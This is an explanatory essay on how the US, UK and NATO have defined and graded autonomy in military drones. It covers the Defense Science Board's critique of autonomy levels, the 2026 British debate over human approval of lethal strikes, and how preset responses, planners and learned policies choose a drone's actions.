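The four levels do not distinguish between behaviours written by people and those produced by the machine. A level 3 drone that starts an action might be triggering a preset response or carrying out a new one produced by its planner. *Autonomy PSC Roadmap Brief* (Junker, 2011), a briefing to the Pentagon's research leadership that June, came closer to this distinction. It labelled three forms of control "direct control", "explicitly programmed" and "loosely supervised". The aim was to reduce human control to defining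 the mission, ideally with a system that understood what the person intended.

The Department of Defense also applied its levels to the use of force. Its armed drones operated at level 1 for engagement decisions, since a person decided both whether to use force and which target to attack. The department expected people to keep making both decisions for unmanned systems for the foreseeable future. The United States had for decades operated some defensive systems with level 3 modes on crewed ships and at military installations. The department then issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012.

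### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and found them unhelpful to designers and even counter-productive. However, it also thought the armed services made too little use of proven autonomous functions such as automatic take-off, landing and path planning.

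The Board's objection was partly historical. Sheridan had created his levels to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. Military planners had turned this kind of description into a development plan, in which engineers would build the functions for one level and then move up to the next. The Board argued that this drew attention to the computer and away from what the person and the computer had to achieve together. The resulting designs could be brittle, working in expected conditions but failing outside them, and the services then needed extra people to compensate.

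The Board also complained that levels encourage engineers to design a vehicle for one fixed level throughout a mission, even though the division of work between operator and vehicle needs to change along the way. The reconnaissance aircraft may fly its own detour while its operator steers the camera by hand. Ten minutes later, the operator may take back control of the route and let the aircraft steer the camera.

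The task force also worried about how commanders understood "autonomy". Commanders who think of it as a quantity inside the machine may take the top of the scale to mean a computer that nobody controls. The Board insisted that there were "no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers". A drone at the roadmap's level 4 also receives its goals from people, who may still intervene, so the apparent contradiction between the Board and the roadmap is more about whether "fully autonomous" is a suitable name for such a drone than about whether engineers could build one.

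The Board's criticism of autonomy levels as a concept is stronger than its evidence that they caused bad designs. It reported that planners had expected to run 20 drone patrols, while commanders later demanded 85, and that a single patrol often needed 170 people. But the Board also blamed rushed deployment, poor training and the growth in demand, which could have caused the same staffing problem without any scale of autonomy.

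The Board's own definition also has a drawback, because it removes the roadmap's distinction between following a path and setting one from a goal. The Board treated any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, including an automatic return to base after the loss of communications. It also considered initiative, and pointed out that planning software can outperform people without appearing to take any, while a health-monitoring program may reroute signals on its own initiative without finding the best solution. It concluded that neither initiative nor superior performance was enough to make a capability autonomous.

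### Echelons, timelines and trade-offs

The Defense Science Board proposed that, instead of using levels, designers consider who uses a system, the phases of its mission, and the problems that more autonomy might create.

The "cognitive echelon" view covers the users at each echelon, or layer of command. A vehicle or sensor operator at the lowest echelon controls movement and checks the machine's condition. A section or team leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for contingencies. A person, software or both can perform each function at each echelon.

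When a storm blocks the reconnaissance aircraft's route, software can help at all three echelons. Onboard software can calculate the detour for the operator. A planning program can show the team leader which other drone could cover the road in the meantime, and a second program can help the commander decide whether watching the road still matters. A scale that rates only the aircraft would leave out the last two programs. The Board found that most existing autonomy served the lowest echelon. Commanders' staffs often still matched dozens of aircraft with dozens of targets largely by hand.

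The mission timeline divides the work by phase. Before take-off, software can plan routes and contingencies, and people can specify how much authority the machine will have and what limits apply. During the main part of the mission, the software can follow waypoints, watch for signs that the plan has failed and produce a new one. At the end, it can sort the collected data, fly the drone home and land it. The Board expected people and software to "interchange initiative and roles" as events changed, so a drone did not gain initiative permanently by reaching a certain level.

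The third view concerns trade-offs. The Board compared autonomy to a balloon that expands what a system can do but bursts if designers ignore any of five tensions:

| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones | The system becomes brittle |
| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | The system keeps following a bad plan |
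| Impact | Central control against distributed control | Coordination becomes expensive |
| Perspectives | A close local view against a wide one | Data overload slows decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals against long-term ones | Cooperation between people and machines breaks down |

The trade-off over plans matters most for a drone that works out its own course of action. To save computing time, its software may assume that most of the situation is unchanged since the last calculation. It can then keep producing efficient routes for watching a road after the convoy has passed. Even if the software notices the change, a quick algorithm may not search widely enough to find a useful new plan. The Board wanted systems that could use a commander's intent to check whether a plan still made sense, and devote more computing power to planning when it did not.

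The Predator, an American armed reconnaissance drone, illustrates two of the other trade-offs. The extra data it collected required 30 per cent more analysts, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. The Board also thought the services could save 30 per cent of the Predator's operating costs by automating take-off and landing.

This framework gives designers better questions than a scale does, but it is far less convenient. The answers could fill many pages and are hard to fit into a radio message or a contract summary. Even the Board's report mixes up the descriptions of impact and perspectives in one of its lists. The Board presented the framework as a candidate for the Pentagon to refine.

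### The case for keeping levels

The best defence of levels is that people from different organisations need a quick way to compare systems. NIST's working group gave easier communication as a main purpose of its common terms. If two manufacturers offer drones for the same job, and one navigates at level 2 of the Pentagon's scale and the other at level 3, a buyer can tell that the operator has to switch on the first drone's functions, while the second may start some actions itself.

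Levels also avoid much of the Board's criticism if people apply them to one function at a time. The Pentagon did this when it described armed drones as level 1 for engagement decisions. This short description shows who chooses the target and remains true when the autopilot is flying the aircraft, but it gives engineers no guidance on what to build next. According to the Board, Sheridan meant his levels to describe an interaction at a given moment, which is close to how the Pentagon used them.

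Level numbers are useful shorthand between programmes only if everyone has the same scale in mind. On the X-45 scale, level 3 meant that the machine acted unless someone stopped it, while in the roadmap it meant that the machine could start actions within its tasks. Levels are also a poor basis for safety decisions unless they come with the details they leave out, especially how long a person has to intervene and what the machine will do if the radio link fails.

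### Flexible autonomy

The 2011 roadmap had mentioned "sliding" or "flexible" autonomy on the same page as its table of levels. The Department of Defense wanted the level to change during operation to suit the operator's workload and apparent intent. In 2015, the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* made flexible autonomy central to its plans for people and machines working together. The report came from the office of Mica Endsley, the service's chief scientist. That office advises the Air Force but does not set its policy.

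Under flexible autonomy, control of a task, a subsystem or an entire vehicle passes back and forth between a person and the software. The reconnaissance aircraft might fly itself to the road while its operator studies earlier pictures. When a suspicious truck appears, the operator could take over both the route and the camera, then return only the route to the software. A single level of autonomy for the whole flight would not describe these changes.

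In the Air Force's plan, the person would normally decide when control changes hands, after considering the risk, the need for speed and how far to trust the software with that job. The software could take control by itself only in limited cases, such as when time was very short or lives were in immediate danger. In robotics terms, most transfers would be human-initiative and a few mixed-initiative. The roadmap seems to leave more to the software, because the software would have to judge the operator's workload and intent before changing the level of autonomy.

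The Air Force still used levels. It described six, from fully manual operation to full autonomy, but applied them to individual functions and expected them to change over time. This largely addressed the Defense Science Board's point about changing roles. At the fifth level, supervisory control, the software performs a whole function while a person can set goals and intervene. At the sixth, the software has full control of the function without human guidance, and a person cannot intervene.

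The U.S. Air Force gave the F-16 fighter's ground-collision system as an example of full autonomy. The system constantly predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and calculates escape paths. At the last possible moment it takes control, pulls the aircraft clear, levels the wings and returns control to the pilot. It acts directly on its own initiative, but only for moments and for one purpose. It does not receive a goal such as "find the supply route" and divide it into tasks, so it would not match the roadmap's level 4. A level 4 drone whose operator can change its goals would not count as fully autonomous on the Air Force's scale.

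Passing control from a drone back to a person is difficult. The Air Force wanted these transfers to be smooth and simple, but its own review of research gave reasons to doubt that they would be. People who monitor automation are slow to notice a problem and work out what has happened, and their attention can decline after as little as half an hour. Automation also often reduces their work when a flight is quiet and adds to it at busy times such as landing. A drone might therefore return control when its operator is least ready.

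As a remedy, the report proposed that the person and the software share an understanding of the situation. A display would have to show how the software interprets events and what it predicts will happen next, as well as the aircraft's speed and fuel. The report also favoured software that criticises a person's plan over software that recommends one first. A bad recommendation can bias the person's choice, and checking it can take extra time. Criticism that comes after the person has made a plan avoids this bias. For example, the software could simulate the operator's proposed route against several possible enemy responses and show where the route fails.

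The report was less firm on the difference between automated and autonomous systems. It described autonomy as a response to situations that programmers had not anticipated, but then called it "well-designed and highly capable automation", which makes the difference one of degree. The 2011 roadmap had drawn a clearer line, based on whether a system could set its own path when given a goal.

### Levels after the Board's advice

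Later American plans still described autonomy as a progression. Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018) reported that the Pentagon expected machines first to help with particular tasks, then to provide operational support as "robotic wingmen" for crewed aircraft. Eventually, it expected people to work with nearly fully autonomous systems in contested areas. The Board's objection to treating autonomy as a series of development steps could also apply to these stages, although they are not numbered, because they describe what the department hoped to field over time.

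Despite the Board's advice, levels of autonomy also remained in use outside the Pentagon. In their 2020 study for the Coast Guard, the National Academies presented NIST's four modes of operation as levels, with automation rising from one to the next. Numbered levels also appear in the Mitchell Institute's 2022 ratings and the 2025 spacecraft scale.

In Australia, Visser's 2026 paper uses the term "delegated autonomy", which resembles the Pentagon's "human delegated" in name but does not match it exactly. A drone that keeps searching its assigned area under set rules after losing its radio link would fit Visser's description. In the 2011 table, it could be at level 2 if it only runs a search pattern that a person switched on, or at level 3 if it may also start new actions within the search.

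## British and NATO definitions: following rules or understanding intent, 2004 to 2026

In 2011, the year of the Pentagon's roadmap, the British armed forces adopted a simpler scheme than a scale of levels, separating aircraft that follow rules from aircraft that understand what a commander wants. The definitions appear in the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, 2011). *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review by the retired RAF officer Ian Shields in the service's journal, explains that doctrine notes cover fast-moving subjects and are checked less rigorously than formal doctrine. The ministry presented most of its own note as a contribution to debate, but the army, navy and air force had all agreed its terminology.

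In the note, an automated system responds to its sensors by logically following "a pre-defined set of rules". Anyone who knows the rules can therefore predict its output.

An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It acts on that understanding, and on what it perceives around it, to bring about a desired state. It can choose between several courses of action even if nobody supervises or controls it. People can predict its overall activity, but perhaps not its individual actions.

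Suppose a commander tells a reconnaissance aircraft that she needs to know whether fuel can reach a village by Friday. The aircraft would be autonomous in the British sense only if it understood that a collapsed bridge matters more than the number of trucks on the road, and went to look at the bridge. The commander could predict that it would investigate the supply routes, but not which route it would visit first.

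Under the definition, human oversight and control "may still be present". Autonomy in the British sense is therefore an ability of the machine. A drone could have it while a person watched and held a veto, and a drone without it could still fly alone all day. The ministry called an aircraft "fully automated" if it carried out its whole mission, from take-off to landing, without human intervention. Under NIST's 2004 glossary, the same aircraft would have been fully autonomous.

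### Why complex rules still count as automated

The ministry's explanation set a much higher standard than the definitions did. The ministry wrote that autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware" and must understand a situation as well as a human does. Their responses would match or surpass those of a crewed aircraft. By this standard, the ministry found no autonomous aircraft in service or in development in 2011.

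The ministry also predicted that manufacturers would build aircraft with "very complex sets of control rules" and call them autonomous. It would still class such an aircraft as automated if someone could show that it followed rules or instructions and lacked a human level of understanding. The reconnaissance aircraft would remain automated whether it had fifty rules for avoiding storms or fifty thousand for dealing with storms, missiles and fuel shortages. The ministry counted target detection, target recognition and a programmed response to a lost link as automated functions.

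The Pentagon's roadmap would have classed some of these aircraft as autonomous because their software works out its own path to a goal. The British test would normally class that software as automated because it calculates the path by rules, so the two allies could correctly describe the same aircraft in different terms.

The British test depends on rule-following systems being predictable, but they can be hard to predict even when their rules are known. A programmer who writes a chess program knows all its rules but usually cannot predict its next move without running it. Similarly, when a planner compares a thousand detours, another computer with the same data would choose the same one, but the operator may still be surprised.

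Software trained on examples is harder to classify. If engineers train a program to recognise trucks by showing it thousands of photographs, nobody writes the rules it uses to tell a truck from a barn, and the engineers may not know how it will label a new picture. The program is therefore too unpredictable to fit the definition of an automated system comfortably. It also has no understanding of what the commander wants, so it falls far short of the definition of an autonomous one.

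### "Automation, not autonomy"

In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence moved the definitions into formal doctrine almost unchanged, in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2). Its discussion of the two terms dropped the remark about self-awareness. The ministry told staff to take particular care with the words because it had tied them to its policy on autonomous weapons and its interpretation of international law. It acknowledged that other countries and companies selling drones often used "autonomous" for aircraft the British military would call automated.

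The ministry wanted "increasing automation, not autonomy". It gave the example of a drone that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports any it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to authorise an attack. The drone takes the initiative each time it reports, but under the British definitions it is still automated. Those definitions do not use the term "system initiative", and they do not separate automated from autonomous systems by whether the system takes the initiative.

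Some weapons that fire by themselves also fall on the automated side of the boundary. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that entered service in the 1980s, and a later version called C-RAM can destroy incoming rockets when people would have no time to respond. The ministry accepted this because the guns act only in self-defence and within very narrow limits, and because a person decides those limits before any rocket appears.

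The British definition of an unmanned aircraft requires remote operation, while the American one at the time covered flight "with or without human remote control". A drone that was given a goal and then flew without a remote operator would have been hard to classify as an unmanned aircraft under the British definition, even though the British definition of an autonomous system refers to an "autonomous unmanned aircraft".

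The ministry was less confident about prediction when it discussed legal responsibility. It wrote that predictability is likely to be "inversely proportional to mission and environmental complexity", which fits poorly with a definition of automated systems as predictable. It therefore said that on a long mission in a complex setting, whoever holds legal responsibility would have to supervise to some degree throughout. An armed drone would so need a two-way data link, although the link might not have to be continuous.

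The doctrine also stated that Britain did not possess "fully autonomous weapon systems" and had no intention of developing them. The ministry described these as machines that can understand higher-level intent and decide a course of action without depending on people. This is nearly the same as its definition of any autonomous system, so the word "fully" added very little. The ministry thought such weapons were unlikely to exist in the near future, and that commanders and politicians would probably not want weapons that limited their own decision-making.

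### Whether the bar is too high

Critics objected to the British definition from the beginning. Peace News' *Arms and the man* contrasted it with the meaning scientists and companies used, and suspected the ministry of trying to avoid legal challenges and manage public opinion. After the 2017 doctrine, *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, by the campaign group Article 36, gave the ministry some credit for acknowledging that its definition differed from other states' definitions.

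In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to Parliament, Watts agreed with critics that the reference to higher-level intent in Britain's definition set a "very high (and possibly unattainable) technical bar" and separated Britain from many other states. He wanted any future definition to leave it out. He considered a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, track and strike types of target that people had specified beforehand, within limits that people had set.

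Watts would call a drone an autonomous weapon if it patrolled a square of desert ten kilometres across and attacked anything its software recognised as a tank. Under the 2017 doctrine, the same drone would probably be automated, because it follows instructions without understanding anything about the war. A government using the doctrine's definition could therefore field this drone without breaking a promise never to build fully autonomous weapons.

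The pledge about autonomous weapons, which ministers repeated in public, covered only machines that did not exist. This is a serious objection to the pledge, but it doesn't mean that British doctrine left the drone ungoverned. The ministry also required a legal review of every new weapon and promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and both commitments applied to automated weapons.

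A broad definition of autonomy can include too much. JAPCC, the NATO-accredited air power centre, has described autonomy as a platform's ability to accomplish a pre-defined mission "with or without further human interaction". That would include a survey drone photographing a wheat field, and would seem to include the cruise missiles that another JAPCC paper classes as automated. Elsewhere, JAPCC calls a car navigation system "technically autonomous" because it chooses the best route and changes it to avoid traffic jams. The centre admits that no one would ordinarily call it that, since most people understand autonomy in a philosophical sense.

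The British definition of "autonomous" excludes autopilots. If it included them, a pledge not to build autonomous weapons would mean little, because no modern air force could keep it. The definition used by the ministry's own Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) also excludes autopilots, but it does not require a system to understand anyone's intent. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing from Parliament's science and technology office, quotes Dstl's definition of autonomy as "using AI to determine its own course of action". Such a system can respond to situations that nobody programmed it for.

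The three definitions would probably classify four imaginary drones as follows:

| What the drone does | British doctrine, 2011 and 2017 | Dstl | JAPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies a stored survey route and lands | Automated | Automated | Autonomous |
| Works out its own way round a storm | Automated | Autonomous, if its planner counts as AI | Autonomous |
| Searches an area and attacks any tank it recognises | Automated | Autonomous, if it uses AI to choose its actions | Autonomous |
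| Understands a commander's intent as well as an officer would, and chooses a plan | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Only the laboratory's definition distinguishes the survey drone from the tank hunter, and that distinction matters most for governing weapons. Its weakness is that it relies on the term "AI", so a company that wanted to avoid the label could argue that its planner was ordinary software.

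### The definitions that remain in force

Britain has withdrawn both doctrine texts. The 2017 publication replaced the 2011 note, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's website. The ministry later replaced the 2017 publication with *UK Air Power*, its main doctrine for air operations.

The 2017 publication credited its two definitions to a separate collection of British military terms. The 2023 edition of that collection, the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm*, contains neither definition. Its list of recent changes does not mention them, so the ministry probably removed them earlier.

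The supplement instead directs staff to start with the *Concise Oxford English Dictionary*. If its definition does not suit their purpose, they should check NATOTerm, the alliance's terminology database, and only then the British supplement. The ministry kept this order when it updated the supplement in March 2025. A British officer who needs an official meaning for "autonomous" is therefore likely to end up using NATO's definition.

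An entry in NATOTerm does not necessarily have the alliance's approval. The database holds more than 20,000 terms and marks each with one of four colours:

- Green means that the definition has passed through NATO's approval process, and British staff should use it wherever possible in place of a British one.
- Blue means that NATO has copied the definition faithfully from another body, such as the United Nations.
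- Yellow means that the definition has appeared in NATO publications without formal approval, so staff should use it with caution.
- Red means that NATO has cancelled the definition and keeps it only for reference.

NATO's printed glossary, AAP-06, reissued in 2019, gives the date each entry became "NATO Agreed". Like the British definition, NATO's definition of autonomy, as CEPA quotes it, allows for actions that people may not be able to predict.

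A four-level scale from 2004, attributed to NATO's industrial advisory group, separates remotely controlled, automated, autonomous non-learning and autonomous learning systems. Under the British test, a system that does not learn would usually count as automated, because it keeps the rules its engineers gave it. It could still be autonomous on the 2004 scale. The separate level for learning systems is useful to anyone who has to test a drone, because a system that changes itself in service may no longer behave as it did in trials.

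Kuptel and Williams's multinational guidance, written in a 2013–2014 project, treated autonomy as a matter of degree, defining it as the extent to which a system, or one of its functions, can operate with varying levels of human oversight. Software makes this possible through abilities such as learning, categorizing and solving problems, which let the system reach its goals in unpredictable surroundings. "Automatic" functioning, by contrast, requires fixed inputs, fixed rules and defined outputs.

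This approach works better for the software that recognises trucks. Battlefield photographs are not fixed inputs, and categorising them is one of the listed abilities, so an assessor could call the recognition function autonomous without claiming that the whole aircraft understands its orders. An engineer can also test how well software categorises pictures, but it is much harder to say what test would show that a machine understands a commander's intent.

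### From the machine's understanding to human involvement

British usage was loosening before the UK Ministry of Defence withdrew its definitions. *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), published by the ministry, notes in a footnote that people used the "A" in "RAS" to mean either "automated" or "autonomous". A year earlier, the ministry had told staff in its doctrine to take particular care with the difference.

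The RAF went further when it published a strategy for Autonomous Collaborative Platforms, uncrewed aircraft that would support its crewed ones. It wrote that its experiments had shown the technologies to be "ready now". Air Chief Marshal Sir Rich Knighton, then head of the service, expected to field an operational capability within a year, according to the RAF's announcement. Under the 2011 explanation of "autonomous", these aircraft would have had to be self-aware, so the RAF was evidently using the word in a more ordinary sense. NATO was too when it wrote, in the summary of its Autonomy Implementation Plan, that autonomous systems were already having a tangible effect on security and defence.

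Ministers kept repeating the pledge not to build fully autonomous weapons while its meaning changed. A 2022 policy document, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In June 2023 the defence minister James Cartlidge stated both the new requirement and the old pledge in Parliament, as Anews reported in *UK minister* (2023). In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the government redefined the weapons it was promising not to build as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability.

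Between 2017 and 2024, the focus of the pledge moved from what a machine could understand to what people did. This answered part of the critics' case, because the tank-hunting drone could now fall under the pledge if nobody was appropriately involved in its use. But the government had not specified how much involvement was appropriate. Having a person set the search area and target types might be enough in an empty desert but not in a town, and the ministry would make that judgement itself.

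In December 2023, a House of Lords committee called for an operational definition of autonomous weapons that did not depend on any particular technology, so that the government could make meaningful policy decisions. It also asked for meaningful human control at every stage of a weapon's life. The government replied that it was already proceeding with caution and had committed to meaningful human control, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*.

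### The debate of 2026

In March 2026 the ministry still said it had no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. By then it had chosen 26 companies for four-year contracts on software to support decisions about targets, as part of an army programme called Asgard. Such software can advise a person without choosing the target itself, so the contracts did not contradict the ministry's statement.

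Two months later, Al Carns, the armed forces minister, raised the possibility of removing human approval when he spoke to Charles Clover of the Financial Times after a drone industry meeting in Riga. According to the newspaper's report of 30 May, *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, ministers were re-examining the principle that people should always choose the targets of lethal weapons, and some officials wanted human involvement to become optional.

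Carns said there must be a human in the loop, but Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because its enemies would not care about having one. The Financial Times understood "when required" to mean in exceptional circumstances. Carns insisted that his views fitted current policy, and pointed out that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

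Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) summarised the story as British officials considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. British policy probably never contained such a strict requirement. The 2017 doctrine promised human control, but allowed a person to exercise it by setting a weapon's parameters in advance. The 2022 policy required human involvement, but did not say that a person must pick each target. Jessica Dorsey, an international law specialist at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. She warned that doing so could still put heavy pressure on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians.

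Carns could therefore be right that his position was consistent with the written policy. But a missile that looks for a target during a short flight towards a known enemy position differs from a drone that searches a large area for hours, because the person who fires the missile has a fairly good idea of what it will find. If Britain treats the two as equivalent because a person set the limits in both cases, its policy will permit much more than most people would expect from the phrase "human in the loop".

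In February 2026 the government opened a study of how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence, and in June it published its Defence Investment Plan. MiGFlug's *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* claims that, under the plan, at least some weapons will make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. MiGFlug is a commercial aviation site, and its account is too weak to establish that policy has changed. The article also describes Project NYX, an army programme for up to 24 armed drones that would fly with Apache helicopters by 2030.

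In *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, the campaign group Drone Wars UK points to changes in how the ministry oversees such projects. A new taskforce has £100 million to speed up the military's adoption of AI and is exempt from some standard financial and procedural controls. The ministry has also replaced its AI ethics panel with a group of expert advisers.

In a later parliamentary answer, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, kept to the existing wording. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, citing UK Defence Journal, reports that he insisted on human involvement in the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets. He also said that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force. Neither statement would require a person to approve each target.

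## How a preset response differs from a course of action the drone works out

The British and NATO definitions do not clearly separate a stored reaction from a plan that software works out in flight. The reaction and the plan differ in how the software reaches its output.

Suppose an unarmed reconnaissance drone is flying to photograph a bridge. It loses its radio link, and at the same moment its receiver picks up a radar ahead. The operator can no longer give it orders, so the drone itself has to start whatever it does next. Engineers could have prepared it for this in four ways, listed roughly in the order in which they appeared:

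| Design | What people fix before the flight | What remains open until the flight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed response | The trigger and the action | Whether and when the trigger occurs |
| Stored table | Several triggers, an action for each, and an order of priority | Which entries apply |
| Planner | The goal, the map, the kinds of route allowed and a formula for comparing routes | The routes, their scores and the choice between them |
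| Learned policy | The training data, the measure of success and the possible outputs | The output that the trained software computes from the sensor readings |

### Fixed responses and stored tables

In one preset response, the drone climbs and returns to base when it loses its link. The radar doesn't change this response because it isn't part of the trigger. Climbing normally helps a drone clear hills and recover its link, but here it may also bring the drone to a height where the radar can detect it.

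Spacecraft have had preset responses since early in spaceflight. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* gives the example of a satellite that automatically points at the sun when its power drops below a set level. The paper places the automatic switch to a safe mode at level 0, the bottom of its scale, although the spacecraft switches without an order.

A stored table can take the radar into account. Staff might write three entries: hold position if the link is lost, divert to a preset waypoint if the link is lost and a radar is ahead, and return to base if fuel is low. The drone behaves differently in different situations, but a person still wrote down each action. Staff also have to decide which entry takes priority, because fuel may be low when the radar appears.

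PX4, a widely used civil autopilot, uses such a table. Its manual page *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists seven actions in order of severity, from ignoring the problem to terminating the flight. If two triggers occur together, the software takes the more severe action. For example, if the owner has set "return" for the loss of manual control and "land" for the loss of the ground station, a drone that loses both will land. For most triggers, the drone first holds its position for a set number of seconds so that the user can override the response. This delay resembles level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which gives a human limited time to veto an action, but nobody can veto the response if every link is down.

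Some of PX4's triggers involve calculation. One compares the battery's remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, including the climb, descent and landing, so it sends a distant drone home earlier than a nearby one. The drone works out when to return during the flight, but the action is preset. If the software has no estimate of the remaining flight time, perhaps because nobody entered the battery's capacity, the trigger never fires, and the owner gets no warning.

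A stored entry can also call a planner. In PX4, the table may specify "return" as the response to a lost link, and the software then plans a route home around areas the owner has marked as forbidden. The destination is therefore preset, but the software works out the route.

### A planner and its weight

In the planner version, staff give the reconnaissance drone its destination, a map and a formula. When the radar appears, the software generates routes to the bridge, estimates the probability of detection on each one, and calculates a score:

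score = distance in km + w × probability of detection

The route with the lowest score wins. The weight, w, is the number of extra kilometres that staff would accept to turn certain detection into no detection at all. Suppose the two best routes are a direct one of 30 km, with a detection probability of 0.4, and a detour of 42 km, with a probability of 0.05. The choice then depends on w:

| w | Score of direct route | Score of detour | Route flown |
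|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 43 | Direct |
| 34 | 43.6 | 43.7 | Direct |
| 35 | 44 | 43.75 | Detour |
| 50 | 50 | 44.5 | Detour |

The detour adds 12 km and lowers the probability of detection by 35 percentage points, which is about 0.34 km of extra distance per point. If staff set w to 20, the limit is 0.2 km per point, so the drone flies direct. If they set it to 50, the limit rises to 0.5 km and the drone takes the detour.

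The drone picks the route in the sense that no person selected the detour, and perhaps no person knew about the radar. But people set the weight that determined the result, without knowing which routes it would lead to and perhaps without considering this kind of flight at all. If somebody chose w = 20 to save fuel on peacetime surveys and nobody changed it before the drone was used in war, the drone will fly past the radar.

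The formula also limits the drone to routes to the bridge, a restriction that staff could overlook. The planner cannot hold position or go home. Even if staff raised w to 1,000, giving the direct route a score of 430 and the detour 92, the drone would still fly the detour. It could abandon the mission only if staff had made going home an option and specified how to score it. The simple table, by contrast, includes both "hold" and "return".

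### A policy learned from data

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers train a learned policy rather than writing it line by line. For the reconnaissance drone, they might run 100,000 simulated flights and reward those that reach the bridge quickly and undetected. A training program would adjust the thousands of numbers inside a neural network until the network earned high rewards. On the real flight, the network would take in the radar's direction, the fuel level and the state of the link, and output a left turn.

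The network does not have to generate or compare complete routes. Its trade-off between distance and detection is spread across its internal numbers, so staff have no single w to adjust before take-off. To make the drone more cautious, engineers would normally have to retrain the network with different rewards. Training usually finishes before the flight, and in that case the network does not keep learning in the air.

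ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, exists both as stored tables and as a learned policy, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Its designers used an optimisation program on the ground to calculate the expected penalty for each of five pieces of advice: turn left weakly or strongly, turn right weakly or strongly, or do nothing. They did this for a very large number of situations, defined by factors such as the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the speed of each aircraft. In flight, the software looks up the nearest stored situation and selects the advice with the lowest penalty.

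*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reported that the stored data tables were too large for existing avionics, and that neural networks trained to approximate them performed as well in simulation. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the tables took up more than 2 gigabytes, while the 45 networks needed about 3 megabytes. The paper added that nobody had proved that the networks would prevent a collision from every starting position.

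### Is a planner just a longer list of rules?

A sceptic can object that people programmed the planner too. They supplied its formula, its map and its method of generating routes, and it always produces the same route from the same readings. On this view, the detour is a preset response with a complicated trigger. British doctrine similarly classed aircraft with very complex rules as automated.

Some definitions of autonomy allow a system to follow rules. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh, 2020) quotes one by Stenger and colleagues, in which an autonomous system selects among several possible sequences of actions according to its current knowledge and "internally defined criteria and rules". The planner fits this definition, so it can follow rules and still make a choice.

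Engineers could copy the planner into a table by running it on every possible situation and storing the answers. With 10 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether fuel is low or a radar is ahead, the table would need 1,024 rows. An officer who spent ten seconds on each row could check them all in less than three hours. With 30 conditions, the table would need more than a billion rows, and checking them at the same rate would take about 340 years without a break.

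Computer scientists argued in the late 1980s over how quickly a table of preset responses grows. Schoppers, in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, had proposed giving a robot reactions to the situations its designers anticipated, instead of one sequence of steps, so that it would have a response ready if somebody interfered with its work. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that a table covering every situation doubles in size with each extra yes-or-no sensor.

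Ginsberg also argued, by counting, that most large tables cannot be condensed into a small electronic circuit, because there are far more possible tables than small circuits. The reconnaissance drone, with ten conditions and three actions, has 3 to the power of 1,024 possible tables, a number with 489 digits. Ginsberg concluded that a machine in a complex setting must do some of its reasoning while operating.

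Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that real tasks, unlike arbitrary tables, have patterns that a designer can exploit. His program Blockhead copied a stack of lettered blocks in a simulated world of 45 blocks, which allowed about 10^56 arrangements. Its control circuit needed only 152 gates because it ignored almost everything. To uncover a block, for example, it moved whatever was on top without identifying it. Chapman himself called the program trivial, and its simulated vision had direct access to the data about the blocks, so its task was far easier than flying a drone past a radar. The principle still applies to the drone's table, where a single rule that sends the drone home whenever fuel is low fills in half of the billion rows.

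The disagreement was narrower than it first appeared. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) described stored reactions as a way to respond faster by using more memory. Ginsberg accepted that designers could prepare for all reasonably likely contingencies. His rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning.

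Jonsson and Backstrom later gave the argument a mathematical basis in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. They proved that, for planning problems in general, a stored plan cannot be at once small, fast and certain to reach every reachable goal. The proof relies on an assumption about the difficulty of computation that most specialists accept. An enormous decision tree can supply each answer quickly, while a small planner can do the same job but may take extremely long.

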